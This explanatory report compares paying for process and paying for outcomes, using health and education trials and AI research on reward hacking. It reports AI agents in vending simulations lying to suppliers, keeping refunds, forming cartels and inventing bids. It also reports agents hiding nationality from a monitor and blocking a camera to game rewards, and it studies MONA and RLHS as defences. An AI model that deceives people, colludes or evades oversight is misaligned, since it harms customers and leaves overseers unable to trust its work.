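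Hospitals may have used the extra space on the claim form to describe their patients more accurately, so the change to the form is not itself evidence of gaming. But it does show that a hospital can improve an adjusted outcome without changing the outcome itself, if the hospital writes the records that the adjustment uses. An auditor could limit this by counting the same number of diagnoses in every year, or by checking a sample of the recorded illnesses against test results.

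### Vending machines and the choice of means

An outcome measure also gives the same credit for a result however someone achieved it. Andon Labs, which tests the safety of AI systems, has produced examples of this with a simulated business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the test, in which an AI agent runs a vending-machine company for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and bargaining with suppliers. The agent starts with $500, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location.

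Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,017 on average, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to Inc. Claude also lied to suppliers and customers. It offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then kept the money. In the competitive version, it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. "My pricing coordination worked!" it wrote, according to Futurism. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later.

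Later models did not steadily improve. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier Claude models, and had dropped the other deceptive and power-seeking tactics. The model also performed worse. Honest dealing may have cost it money, but Andon Labs also noticed that, at its highest effort setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as its predecessor and had to condense its memory more than twice as often.

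The deception returned with Claude Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower" and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* also reports that it was the only model to propose price-fixing in competition with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

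In a simulated vending competition with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, reported in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached a record average of $11,182. It invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with other agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

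These results show that several leading models will deceive others when they have a financial target and nobody intervenes. However, they come from a simulation in which fraud carries fewer risks than in a real business, with no courts and no reputation to lose after the year ends. Andon Labs also tested models that had already been trained, so the results do not show that training on profits made them dishonest.

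Whether this counts as gaming depends on the owner's goal. If the owner wants only money, the final balance has perfect fidelity, and cartels serve the goal. If the owner wants money earned honestly, the balance measures only part of the goal, and an invented bid can raise the balance without serving the rest. Most owners want honest earnings but may not think to say so until something goes wrong. They could not have detected the deception from the final balance, because $3.50 kept from a customer looks the same in the accounts as $3.50 earned from a sale. It was revealed by what the agents wrote while they worked.

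## Judging an AI's action before or after its consequences are seen

An overseer who read the vending agents' messages as they went out could have penalized the invented bids, whatever the final balance. But she would have had to predict what each message would lead to, and an agent can learn to sway such predictions. If she waited for the results instead, the agent could learn to produce results that only look good.

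Two papers from January 2025 proposed opposite changes to when an AI's action is judged. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) had an overseer approve each action based on how useful they predicted it would be, and kept later results out of the training signal for that action. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) showed evaluators a simulated result before they judged.

### How far ahead training looks

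A measure's place in the causal chain determines what it records, while the optimisation horizon determines which earlier actions get credit for it. Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then a program, and earns points for both. Its developer can use the program's points to adjust only how the agent writes programs, or to adjust how it writes tests as well. The measures are the same either way, but the second option has a longer horizon, so the agent gains by writing tests that its program can easily pass.

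Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the longer horizon. At step i, it favours the action that leads to the largest expected value of:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. Process supervision rewards every step, but this does not shorten the sum, so an early step still gets credit for any later reward it makes possible.

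MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the sum with:

rᵢ + Aᵢ

Aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Although the training is short-sighted, the overseer can look as far ahead as she likes when making this estimate. The agent can therefore still learn to carry out long plans, but it learns them from her approval of each step rather than from their outcomes. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say the aim is to produce agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that humans can predict, even if humans could not tell when an agent was behaving badly.

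MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get a high reward. For example, writing weak tests earns the agent nothing extra until it also writes a program that passes them.

Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove which variables an agent has an incentive to control under MONA. An agent has a *control incentive* on a variable if it could get more reward by controlling that variable directly. This requires a path of arrows in the diagram from the agent's action, through the variable, to a reward used in training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run from each action through all later states to all later rewards. MONA trains the agent only on the current reward and the approval, so the agent has a control incentive on those two and on the current state, but on nothing later. It therefore gains nothing by setting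 up a hack for a later step, though it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current one.

### The same rewards with a shorter horizon

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods had access to the same supervision each time, but they differed in how far ahead the training optimised.

In the test-writing environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to solve it. (The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems for training to improve it much.) Another copy of Gemini scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's score depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed.

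After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, its only test used a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The agent earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on better, hidden tests. The MONA agent earned lower rewards, but its programs did better on the hidden tests.

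A simplified calculation shows why. The score for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the score for the program. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both earn the full 0.1 for correctness, and the agent's program passes 60 per cent of the thorough tests but all the trivial ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, thorough tests lead to a total reward of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and trivial ones to 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1, so training favours trivial tests. Under MONA, only the 0.1 counts when the test-writing is adjusted, so training favours neither. This works even if nobody notices the trick. But MONA gives no extra reward for thoroughness, so the result depends partly on the model writing reasonable tests to begin with.

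The loan environment tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. The agent summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on that summary. The monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers biased the answer key to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one. Accepting applicants whose income exceeded their expenses and rejecting the rest would match the key only 70 per cent of the time. A decision that matched the key earned 1 point and any other decision lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

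The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English and to use that tone in its decision. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its reward dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap made little difference.

The monitor may not have caused this concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, yet the agent still conveyed nationality through tone alone. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

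The third environment is a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's line of sight with a box and then put both boxes in the hole. If the honest route takes 5 moves and the tampering route takes 15, the honest route earns 0.95 and the tampering route earns 1.85. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so training favors it only if rewards are counted far enough ahead to include the second box.

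In the camera environment, the researchers also varied the horizon one step at a time. The agent blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. With accurate approval, a one-step horizon was enough for the agent to learn the intended behaviour. With random errors added to the approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even when the errors were large, some horizons gave good performance without tampering. With no approval, it needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all.

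MONA might have worked only because its agents never happened to try blocking the camera. To check, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked it. MONA training removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach a new agent the intended behaviour.

A longer horizon does not always lead to hacking. The researchers also built an auction environment, where they expected two ordinary agents to take turns winning at tiny prices. The agents tried to coordinate in various ways, such as hinting at their limits in comments, but went back to bidding up to those limits, as agents did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to problems with the learning set-up and call the result inconclusive.

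### Approval based on results

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer arrives at her approval. She could improve her forecast by letting the task run to its end and seeing the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan environment by giving each summary to a copy of the model that was no longer learning, letting it decide on the loan, and using the score for that decision as the approval.

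The hacking returned when the agent learned to express nationality through the tone of its summary, which influenced the copy's decision. Training still optimized reward one step at a time, but a biased summary now earned its reward within a single step.

*Math-Shepherd*'s step labels have the same weakness, because they also depend on later results. MONA requires that approval of an action not depend on observing its results.

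Farquhar and colleagues list ways an overseer could decide whether to approve an action, roughly from safest to least safe. She could ask whether the action would help her finish the task herself. This test is very restrictive, because people can often recognise a good plan that they could not carry out. She could instead estimate how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching what it does next. Less safely, she or the agent could finish the task in a simulator. In the extreme case, she observes the real final reward and passes it back to every step, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

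An accurate forecaster can also reintroduce the problem. Suppose the overseer of the loan agent asks a prediction market how well each summary will score. Traders might notice that the tone reveals the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning why it was expected to score well. An accurate forecast of a flawed measure has the same flaw, so the forecast has to be about whether the action serves the goal.

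### What MONA gives up

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the test-writing environment, the agent could still hard-code the expected test answers when it writes the program. A chatbot can also flatter its user in a single message. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are often easier to detect than multi-step ones, and advise developers to choose steps small enough to evaluate accurately. Steps that small might be hard to find for a very capable system that could do serious damage in one step.

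MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, looked like a blunder to top players, but they later considered it brilliant. An overseer who approved only moves she understood would probably have trained AlphaGo not to play it. This limitation matters less where people can recognise good work but seldom produce it. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each position, MONA in theory does at least as well as the expert.

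The theorem also does not guarantee good behaviour. An agent may carry out the first half of a hack because it happens to earn approval for some other reason. A model may also pursue long-term aims it acquired in other ways, since MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning adds. For these reasons, and because MONA would probably reduce performance, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of 2025. They suggested better monitoring first, and presented MONA as preparation for systems whose hacks people could no longer detect.

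### A small test of learned approval

In the camera environment, the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task perfectly, which a real overseer does not have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried replacing the calculated approval with approval that a program had learned from examples.

Heath, an independent researcher, started from DeepMind's published data. In DeepMind's training runs, the ordinary agent blocked the camera and hacked the reward 91.5 per cent of the time, and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. The MONA agent never hacked the reward this way, and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. These figures confirm what DeepMind reported, but they are not an independent replication because they come from the same runs.

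For the new runs, Heath trained one classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking, and used the difference between the two predictions as approval. In the best of these runs, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time.

The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in DeepMind's experiments, and Heath ran most configurations only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. With more training, the agent might have learned either to do the task or to block the camera.

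### Rating advice after the purchase

Liang and colleagues worked on a problem that MONA leaves open, where a single misleading answer is enough to earn a high rating. Developers often train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, using people's ratings of answers or choices between them. People who judge shopping advice before using the product are partly judging how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot has just shaped that expectation.

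The paper describes two ways to value a conversation with a chatbot:

foresight value = expected utility, given what the customer believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected utility, given what a simulator predicts about the world

The conversation affects what the customer buys in both cases, but it affects the estimate of how good the purchase will be only in the foresight value. A simulator that never sees the conversation can still make mistakes, but what the chatbot says to the customer can't cause them. *Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS) therefore simulates the customer's decision and its result before asking for feedback.

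In the main experiment, a chatbot advised a customer who had to choose between three products, such as televisions. The customer had one essential requirement and in some cases also wanted a low price. The chatbot could see a table of the products' features, but the customer could not. A customer who bought nothing had a utility of 0, and one whose purchase did not meet the requirement had a utility of −1. Otherwise:

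utility = price of the cheapest suitable product ÷ price paid

In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. Sets A and C had it and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Set B cost $1,010, but the table did not list its resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that B had 8K resolution, and the customer chose B. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

If C is the cheapest suitable set, buying it gives a utility of 1, and buying A gives 1,438 ÷ 1,860, or 0.77. Suppose a simulator estimates a 20% chance that B has 8K resolution. The customer who believes the chatbot expects a utility of 1 from B, but the hindsight value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1), or −0.6.

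A large language model played the customer during training, and for each task it compared about 10,000 pairs of conversations, each pair from two different shops. The researchers checked its choices in ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people, and it chose the same shop as the majority every time. They then trained a smaller model, Llama-2-7b, with two common methods. PPO first trains a reward model on the comparisons, while DPO learns from them directly. The table shows the customers' average rating, on a scale from −1 to 1, and their average utility.

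| Training | Feedback | Rating | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Hindsight, chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Under immediate feedback, ratings rose during training while utility fell. The final rating of 0.97 equals about 4.9 out of 5. A utility of −0.71 means that customers would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. At least 71 per cent of them bought something that did not meet their requirement, which is the only result that scores below zero.

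With hindsight, ratings and utility rose together, and utility ended at 0.18. Even perfect advice would have averaged less than 1, because sometimes none of the three products was suitable. Using the small chatbot's own model as the simulator made the simulated results less accurate, but utility still became positive. This fits the argument that independence from the conversation matters more than accuracy. The same pattern appeared with a different model that recommended restaurants and online courses.

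### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online, half of whom used each version. The participants asked about a required feature or the price, read answers that the chatbots had generated beforehand, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service immediately. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

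| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at them would have seen no reason to prefer either chatbot. But the ratings differed in how well they tracked utility. Participants who gave the chatbot trained with hindsight higher immediate ratings tended to have higher utility. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, there was no significant relationship, so the ratings were close to useless as a guide to utility, even though participants were asked the same question at the same point.

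The participants made pretend purchases, and the result was unusually easy to state because a product either had the feature or did not. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer processes with many stages may need more elaborate simulations.

The experiments also leave open how much of the benefit came from waiting, because evaluators judging in hindsight had learned something new about the product. An evaluator with access to the product table could have caught the false claim about set B before anyone bought it. The experiments had no such evaluator, so they show only that uninformed forecasts make poor rewards.

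### What the agent can influence

MONA and RLHS deal with different kinds of influence. In RLHS, the shopping chatbot could change what the customer believed and bought, but not whether a television had 8K resolution. A lie made the forecast better and the result worse, so looking at the result exposed the lie. In MONA, the test-writing agent could change the result the developer would see, so an evaluator who waited to see its program pass all ten tests would have been more impressed than one who looked only at the tests.

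Each method would probably fail in the other's environment. If a MONA overseer used the customer's immediate rating as approval, the chatbot would earn a high reward for the false claim in a single step, so shortening the horizon would not help. If an RLHS evaluator saw the scores of the loan decisions, the summaries that hinted at nationality would look best. In the camera environment, an evaluator who relied on the camera would see nothing wrong after the agent blocked it.

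The loan experiment with the frozen copy has almost the same structure as RLHS. In both, the agent writes something, a separate decision-maker acts on it, and the agent receives the score for that decision. In RLHS, steering the customer towards the wrong television lowered the score because the score recorded what the customer needed. The loan experiment used a biased answer key, so the agent scored higher when it steered the copy towards rejecting English applicants. Hindsight therefore works only as well as the record of the result, and a more realistic simulator would not fix a biased answer key.

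In response to RLHS, Farquhar and colleagues class the sycophancy it addresses as a single-step hack and warn that using hindsight to fix it can make multi-step hacks possible. For future systems more capable than people, they think it safer to keep judging actions by foresight and to address single-step hacks with *scalable oversight*, methods that help people judge work they could not evaluate unaided. Liang and colleagues expect hindsight to become more useful as AI improves, because more capable models will simulate results more accurately.

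The disagreement is partly about which failure will be harder to fix. Farquhar and colleagues' proposal needs overseers who can recognize a bad action even when it is persuasive, which the simulated shoppers could not do. Liang and colleagues' proposal needs results that the agent cannot manipulate, which is harder to ensure as agents take more steps and gain access to more of the systems that record their work. Neither paper compares the two methods on a task where an agent can both mislead the evaluator and tamper with the result.

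## Experiments that pay for different links in the same chain

Comparing results from different fields does not show how much the choice of link matters by itself. British doctors paid for following procedures and New York surgeons whose patients' death rates were published differed in their work, their patients, the stakes and who kept the records. To isolate the effect of the link, an experimenter has to pay similar people in one setting for different links and take every measure the same way in each group.

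### Maternity clinics in Karnataka

Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2019), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, came close to this in rural Karnataka, in southern India. They recruited private providers, mostly doctors, who delivered babies in small clinics, and randomly assigned them to three contracts. After five dropped out, 38 providers could earn money for following guidelines, 53 for their patients' health, and 44 for neither.

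Mohanan and colleagues call the two paid contracts "input" and "output" contracts. In a logic model, their inputs would mostly be classed as process, because the guidelines list what to do for a mother, and their outputs as outcomes, because haemorrhage is the harm the care should prevent. The trial therefore provides little evidence about paying for resources or attendance, as the experiments in Udaipur did.

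The guideline contract covered five areas of care recommended by the World Health Organization, from pregnancy check-ups to advice on newborn care. Clinics in the region usually gave about 65 per cent of the recommended care during childbirth, so a provider earned 750 rupees for each percentage point above 65. The results contract covered haemorrhage, sepsis (a severe infection), pre-eclampsia (dangerous high blood pressure in pregnancy) and newborn deaths. It paid 850 rupees for each percentage point a clinic's haemorrhage rate fell below the usual 35 per cent, and 15,000 rupees if no newborn died. Either contract could pay up to about 150,000 rupees ($2,700), slightly more than 15 per cent of a specialist's salary. Unpaid providers received the same guidelines, so information alone cannot explain the differences between the groups.

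Interviewers measured both care and health by visiting 2,895 mothers at home one to three weeks after the birth and asking what the staff had done and what symptoms the mothers had had. Both contracts therefore used the same survey, which the providers did not control. The researchers had tested possible questions by having nurses watch 150 deliveries and comparing the nurses' notes with the mothers' later answers. Using the providers' own estimates would have been riskier even if the providers were honest, since staff who judge blood loss by eye tend to underestimate it by a third.

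By this measure, 36.5 per cent of mothers at the unpaid clinics had a haemorrhage. The rate was 8.4 percentage points lower under the guideline contract and 7.4 points lower under the results contract, reductions of 23 and 20 per cent. Each estimate has a margin of error of nearly 6 points, so one contract may have been moderately better than the other. Neither contract clearly changed the rates of sepsis, pre-eclampsia or newborn death, which providers had less room to improve. For example, 99 per cent of unpaid providers already wore gloves during deliveries, which helps prevent sepsis.

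It is less clear how the guideline contract worked, because the providers' scores for following the guidelines did not clearly rise in any of the five areas. Mohanan and colleagues point out that each score combines many steps, and only a few of them affect bleeding. Looking at single steps, they found that both paid groups were about 7 percentage points more likely to stock injectable drugs that control bleeding, though 93 per cent of unpaid clinics already had them. Their explanation is plausible, but they had not planned the analysis of single steps in advance.

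Another trial in rural India, which Mohanan and colleagues cite, had the opposite result. Staff coached on a childbirth checklist carried out more of its steps, but mothers' and babies' health did not clearly improve. Apparently, a process score can stay flat while the few steps that matter improve, or rise when those steps have not improved.

### Why paying for results cost more

Providers on the results contract earned 56,812 rupees on average, compared with 13,850 for those on the guideline contract. J-PAL's *Designing Contracts for Healthcare Providers in India* concludes that rewarding "inputs" was more cost-effective. Mohanan and colleagues limit that conclusion to the two contracts they tested. They did not know in advance how providers would respond, and they call the similar health gains a convenient accident. A less generous results contract might have achieved the same gains.

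They also suggest that the gap may include a premium for risk, since providers on the results contract could work harder and still get poor results through bad luck. The same risk lowers the best pay rate in Baker's model. But nobody negotiated the rates in Karnataka, so the gap isn't extra pay that providers demanded. Risk-averse providers also didn't respond to the results contract in a clearly different way from the rest.

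Part of the gap comes from the payment formulas. At the unpaid clinics, 1.2 per cent of newborns died. At that rate, if deaths are independent, a clinic with 21 surveyed mothers, about the average, has a 77 per cent chance of recording no newborn deaths. Such a clinic could therefore expect about 11,600 rupees from the newborn bonus alone without changing anything, almost as much as the average provider earned from the whole guideline contract.

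Chance variation also raised the payments for haemorrhage. If a clinic's true rate is exactly 35 per cent and the sample is 21 mothers, the standard deviation of its measured rate is about 10 points. The clinic earns 850 rupees for each point the measured rate falls below 35 per cent and loses nothing when it is above, so it receives about 3,500 rupees on average without improving. The guideline contract was cheap partly because the scores it paid for barely changed.

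### Knowing which steps work

The two contracts also require different knowledge. A provider paid for following guidelines only has to carry out the listed steps, while one paid for results has to work out which steps improve health, and may be wrong.

Mohanan and colleagues build this into a model in which health depends on two kinds of effort, each multiplied by how well it works. Suppose one unit of effort on giving a drug adds 4 units of health, one unit on massage adds 1, and the cost of effort is the same as in the worked example of Baker's model. With pay of 1 per unit of health, a well-informed provider puts 4 units of effort into the drug and 1 into massage, and produces 4 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 17 units of health. A provider who mistakenly swaps the two values puts 1 unit into the drug and 4 into massage, and produces 4 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 8, less than half as much health for the same total effort.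 A contract that pays for giving the drug avoids this mistake, but it also stops a well-informed provider from adapting to local conditions.

The model predicts that training matters more under the results contract. Just under 60 per cent of the providers had advanced qualifications in obstetrics or a related field. The table shows the estimated change in the haemorrhage rate, in percentage points, relative to unpaid providers with similar training.

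| Provider's training | Paid for guidelines | Paid for results |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | −5.2 | −0.7 |
| Advanced | −10.6 | −10.1 |

The results contract seems to have had almost no effect on providers with basic training. Those with advanced training did about equally well whether they were paid for results or for following guidelines. They did better only when compared with less qualified providers on the same contract.

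Even that difference, 9.4 points with a standard error of 5.2, is uncertain, and it is no longer statistically significant once the analysis controls for the better equipment at more qualified providers' clinics. In the version published in 2021, Mohanan and colleagues say only that these providers "may have performed better" under output contracts. More of them reported trying new strategies when paid for results, which fits the theory, but this evidence is self-reported.

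### An earlier summary with a different result

The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which helped fund the trial, has published a different result. Its 2020 summary, *Improving maternal and child health programmes in India*, reports that paying providers to follow guidelines cut haemorrhage by 28 per cent and that paying them for results had no such effect. It suggests that providers responded less to the results contract because their effort might go unrewarded. 3ie's October 2017 brief, *Improving maternal and child health in India*, also reports fewer haemorrhages under the guideline contract than under the results contract.

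The brief draws on an August 2016 report for 3ie by Mohanan, Miller and colleagues. *The Costs of Asymmetric Information in Performance Contracts*, a draft paper by the same researchers from the same month, already described comparable results under both contracts, with haemorrhage rates about 20 per cent lower. Neither the brief nor the 2019 paper explains the discrepancy. An earlier analysis may have used different statistical adjustments and found an effect for the results contract that was just too small to count as significant. Readers can easily take "significant for one contract and not for the other" to mean "only one contract worked", even when the two estimates are close.

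The later paper deserves more weight. Its main analysis corrects for testing several outcomes at once and follows a plan the researchers registered before interviewing any mothers. The paper has also since appeared in an academic journal.

### Neglected newborns and a search for gaming

Under the results contract, mothers received less advice on caring for their newborns, even though the contract paid for keeping newborns alive. Advice did not drop under the guideline contract, which paid for it directly. Before the trial, about 35 per cent of providers had rated newborn death as the hardest of the four outcomes to improve, and many blamed it on what families did at home. Providers may have put their effort where they expected it to earn them money. Paying for an outcome therefore does not protect the work behind it if the people being paid doubt that the work makes any difference. The trial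 found no clear change in newborn deaths, but deaths were too rare for it to detect a small one.

Mohanan and colleagues also looked for case selection. A contract became void if the provider sent risky patients elsewhere or left them off the patient list. The team surveyed about 75 households near each clinic to look for bad results that the provider had not reported, and found no unusual pattern of referrals.

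Mohanan and colleagues used mothers' characteristics, such as age and medical history, to predict each mother's risk of a complication. The average predicted risk was 46 per cent at unpaid clinics, 52 per cent under the guideline contract and 55 per cent under the results contract. If clinics under contract had selected easy cases, their average would have been lower than at unpaid clinics. The researchers suggest that better care attracted women at higher risk, though they could not test this directly.

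Gaming was difficult because independent interviewers collected the data, the providers did not know the exact questions, and the contracts lasted about a year. A permanent scheme that relied on clinics' own records would give providers more ways to game either measure and more time to find them.

### Paying pupils for books, tests and grades

Fryer (2011), in *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement*, reports experiments that offered money to pupils in three American cities. They involved about 27,000 pupils in 203 schools, roughly half of whom were in the comparison groups. Each city paid for something different:

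- In Dallas, seven- and eight-year-olds earned $2 for each book they read, up to 20 books a semester, if they scored at least 80 per cent on a short computer quiz about it. The average pupil earned about $14.
- In New York, pupils earned money for their scores on ten tests during the year. A perfect score was worth $25 in fourth grade and $50 in seventh, and average earnings were $139 and $232.
- In Chicago, ninth-grade pupils earned $50 for an A, $35 for a B and $20 for a C in each of five courses, every five weeks. They averaged $696, but half of the money was held back until they finished high school.

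Reading a book is part of the process, while test scores and grades are outputs. Fryer judged all three schemes by separate standardised tests that pupils were not paid for. He found no statistically significant effect in any city as a whole. The pooled estimates across the cities were −0.008 standard deviations in reading and 0.008 in mathematics. However, the experiments could not reliably detect effects smaller than 0.15 standard deviations, and the payments were small enough that some smaller effects would have been worth the money.

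The exception was Dallas pupils who took the reading test in English. They gained 0.17 standard deviations, about as much as pupils in Udaipur's camera schools. Pupils in bilingual classes, who took a Spanish test, scored 0.12 lower, although that difference could be due to chance. Fryer suggests that paying them to read, often in English, may have hindered their formal Spanish, but he had no definitive test of this.

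Paying pupils for outputs barely improved those outputs. In New York, pupils paid for their test results did somewhat worse on those tests than unpaid pupils. In Chicago, paid pupils' grades rose by 0.09 standard deviations, which was only marginally significant, and they passed about half a course more. Their scores on a test they were not paid for did not change, but they took it about four months after the scheme ended, and it was only loosely related to their lessons.

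### Did the pupils know what to do?

One of Fryer's explanations is that pupils who were paid for results did not know how to improve them. Pupils in Dallas only had to know how to read a book to get paid. In New York, researchers followed 12 pupils and asked them after each paid test how they could earn more on the next. The pupils were keen. When a lesson on Congress at one school had them propose a new school "law", they voted almost unanimously to take the tests every day. But when asked how to improve, they talked about reading the questions more carefully or checking their answers. None mentioned studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher about a confusing topic.

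Fryer also considers three other explanations. Pupils may have known what to do but lacked the self-control to work for a distant reward. They may also have needed better teachers or more help at home. Or test results may have seemed to depend too much on luck to be worth the effort. The last explanation fits the results, because books, the most predictable way to earn money, had the largest effect, followed by grades and then tests. The evidence for the teaching explanation is mixed. In New York, fourth-grade pupils with more effective mathematics teachers gained more from the payments, but the pattern reversed in seventh grade.

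These experiments cannot show which explanation is right, or even that paying for process works better. Fryer randomised whether a school received payments, but not what the payments were for. Dallas paid for a different link in the chain than New York and Chicago did, but it also differed in its pupils' ages, the size of the payments and the reading software it used. No pupils in Dallas were paid for test scores, so paying for process cannot be compared with paying for scores within the city.

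Fryer (2010) had concluded more firmly in a working paper that rewards for inputs raise achievement but rewards for output are not effective. By 2011 he was calling his comparison between cities speculative. The working paper version included a fourth city, Washington, DC, where pupils could earn up to $10 a day for attendance, good behaviour and other things that varied by school, such as homework or wearing a uniform (Institute of Education Sciences, 2010).

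### Other tests of knowledge

*Performance-based incentives and community health workers’ outputs, a systematic review* describes a study of childcare workers in Indian city slums that tests the role of knowledge more directly. The workers earned 100 rupees for each child whose weight improved, and mothers received a free recipe book. Together, the payment and the book reduced malnutrition from 43.0 to 38.8 per cent in three months, but either alone had a negligible effect. Workers paid for an outcome apparently needed mothers to know what to cook. The size of the reward mattered too, because a follow-up study found that 200 rupees a child reduced malnutrition where 100 did not.

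In a trial in China, Grant Miller and colleagues offered primary school heads money for reducing anaemia, a shortage of healthy red blood cells, among their pupils. Mohanan and colleagues report that anaemia was 25 per cent less common by the end of the school year. They contrast the trial with most health payment schemes in poorer countries, which reward the delivery of services. The result is evidence that paying for outcomes can work even when the people paid have no medical training, but not that it works better than paying them for specific steps.

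*Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity* reports a trial in 230 schools in Pakistan that based some teachers' pay on their managers' judgement and others' on pupils' test scores. Both schemes raised test scores by similar amounts. But under score-based pay, the quality of teaching fell, and pupils did worse on other outcomes than pupils whose teachers were judged by managers. A comparison of test scores alone would have missed this harm. The schemes differed both in which link they paid for and in how they measured it, by a manager's opinion or a marked paper, so either difference may have caused the harm.

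### The payments side by side

The table lists the Karnataka contracts and Fryer's three schemes. "Risk" means the risk of working harder without earning more, since nobody could lose money by taking part. The amounts are averages per provider or pupil.

| Scheme | Link paid | Knowledge needed | Risk | Effect | Average payment | Search for gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnataka, guidelines | Process | How to follow listed steps | Low | 23% less haemorrhage | 13,850 rupees | Case selection and neglected care |
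| Karnataka, results | Outcome | Which steps prevent harm | High | 20% less haemorrhage | 56,812 rupees | Case selection and neglected care |
| Dallas, books | Process | How to read a book | Low | No clear overall effect; gain on English reading test | $14 | Precautions only |
| Chicago, grades | Output | How to earn better grades | Medium | Slightly better grades; no clear effect on unpaid tests | $696 | None reported |
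| New York, tests | Output | How to raise test scores | High | No clear effect on unpaid tests | $139 or $232 | None reported |

Only the Karnataka trial checked whether the people being paid had selected easier cases. Both it and the Pakistani trial looked for neglected work. In Dallas, Fryer tried to prevent cheating by having pupils take each quiz in the school library and allowing only one attempt, but he did not measure cheating. His unpaid tests could show that a rise in paid grades had not carried over to other work, but not whether a pupil had copied or a teacher had marked generously. For the childcare workers and the Chinese school heads, the published summaries give only the effect on health.

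## Choosing and combining measures from different links

Both Karnataka contracts reduced haemorrhages, so a funder cannot learn from the trial which link to choose in general. Organisation theorists had proposed rules for that choice decades earlier, based on what a manager understands about the work and what she can measure.

### Ouchi's and Wilson's schemes

In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, Ouchi (1979) asks whether a manager knows how the work produces its results and whether she can measure them. He calls the results "outputs", but his examples include what this report calls "outcomes".

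| | Manager knows how the work produces results | Manager does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Can measure results | Check either (Apollo moon programme) | Check results (fashion boutique) |
| Cannot measure results | Check process (tin-can factory) | Neither works (research laboratory) |

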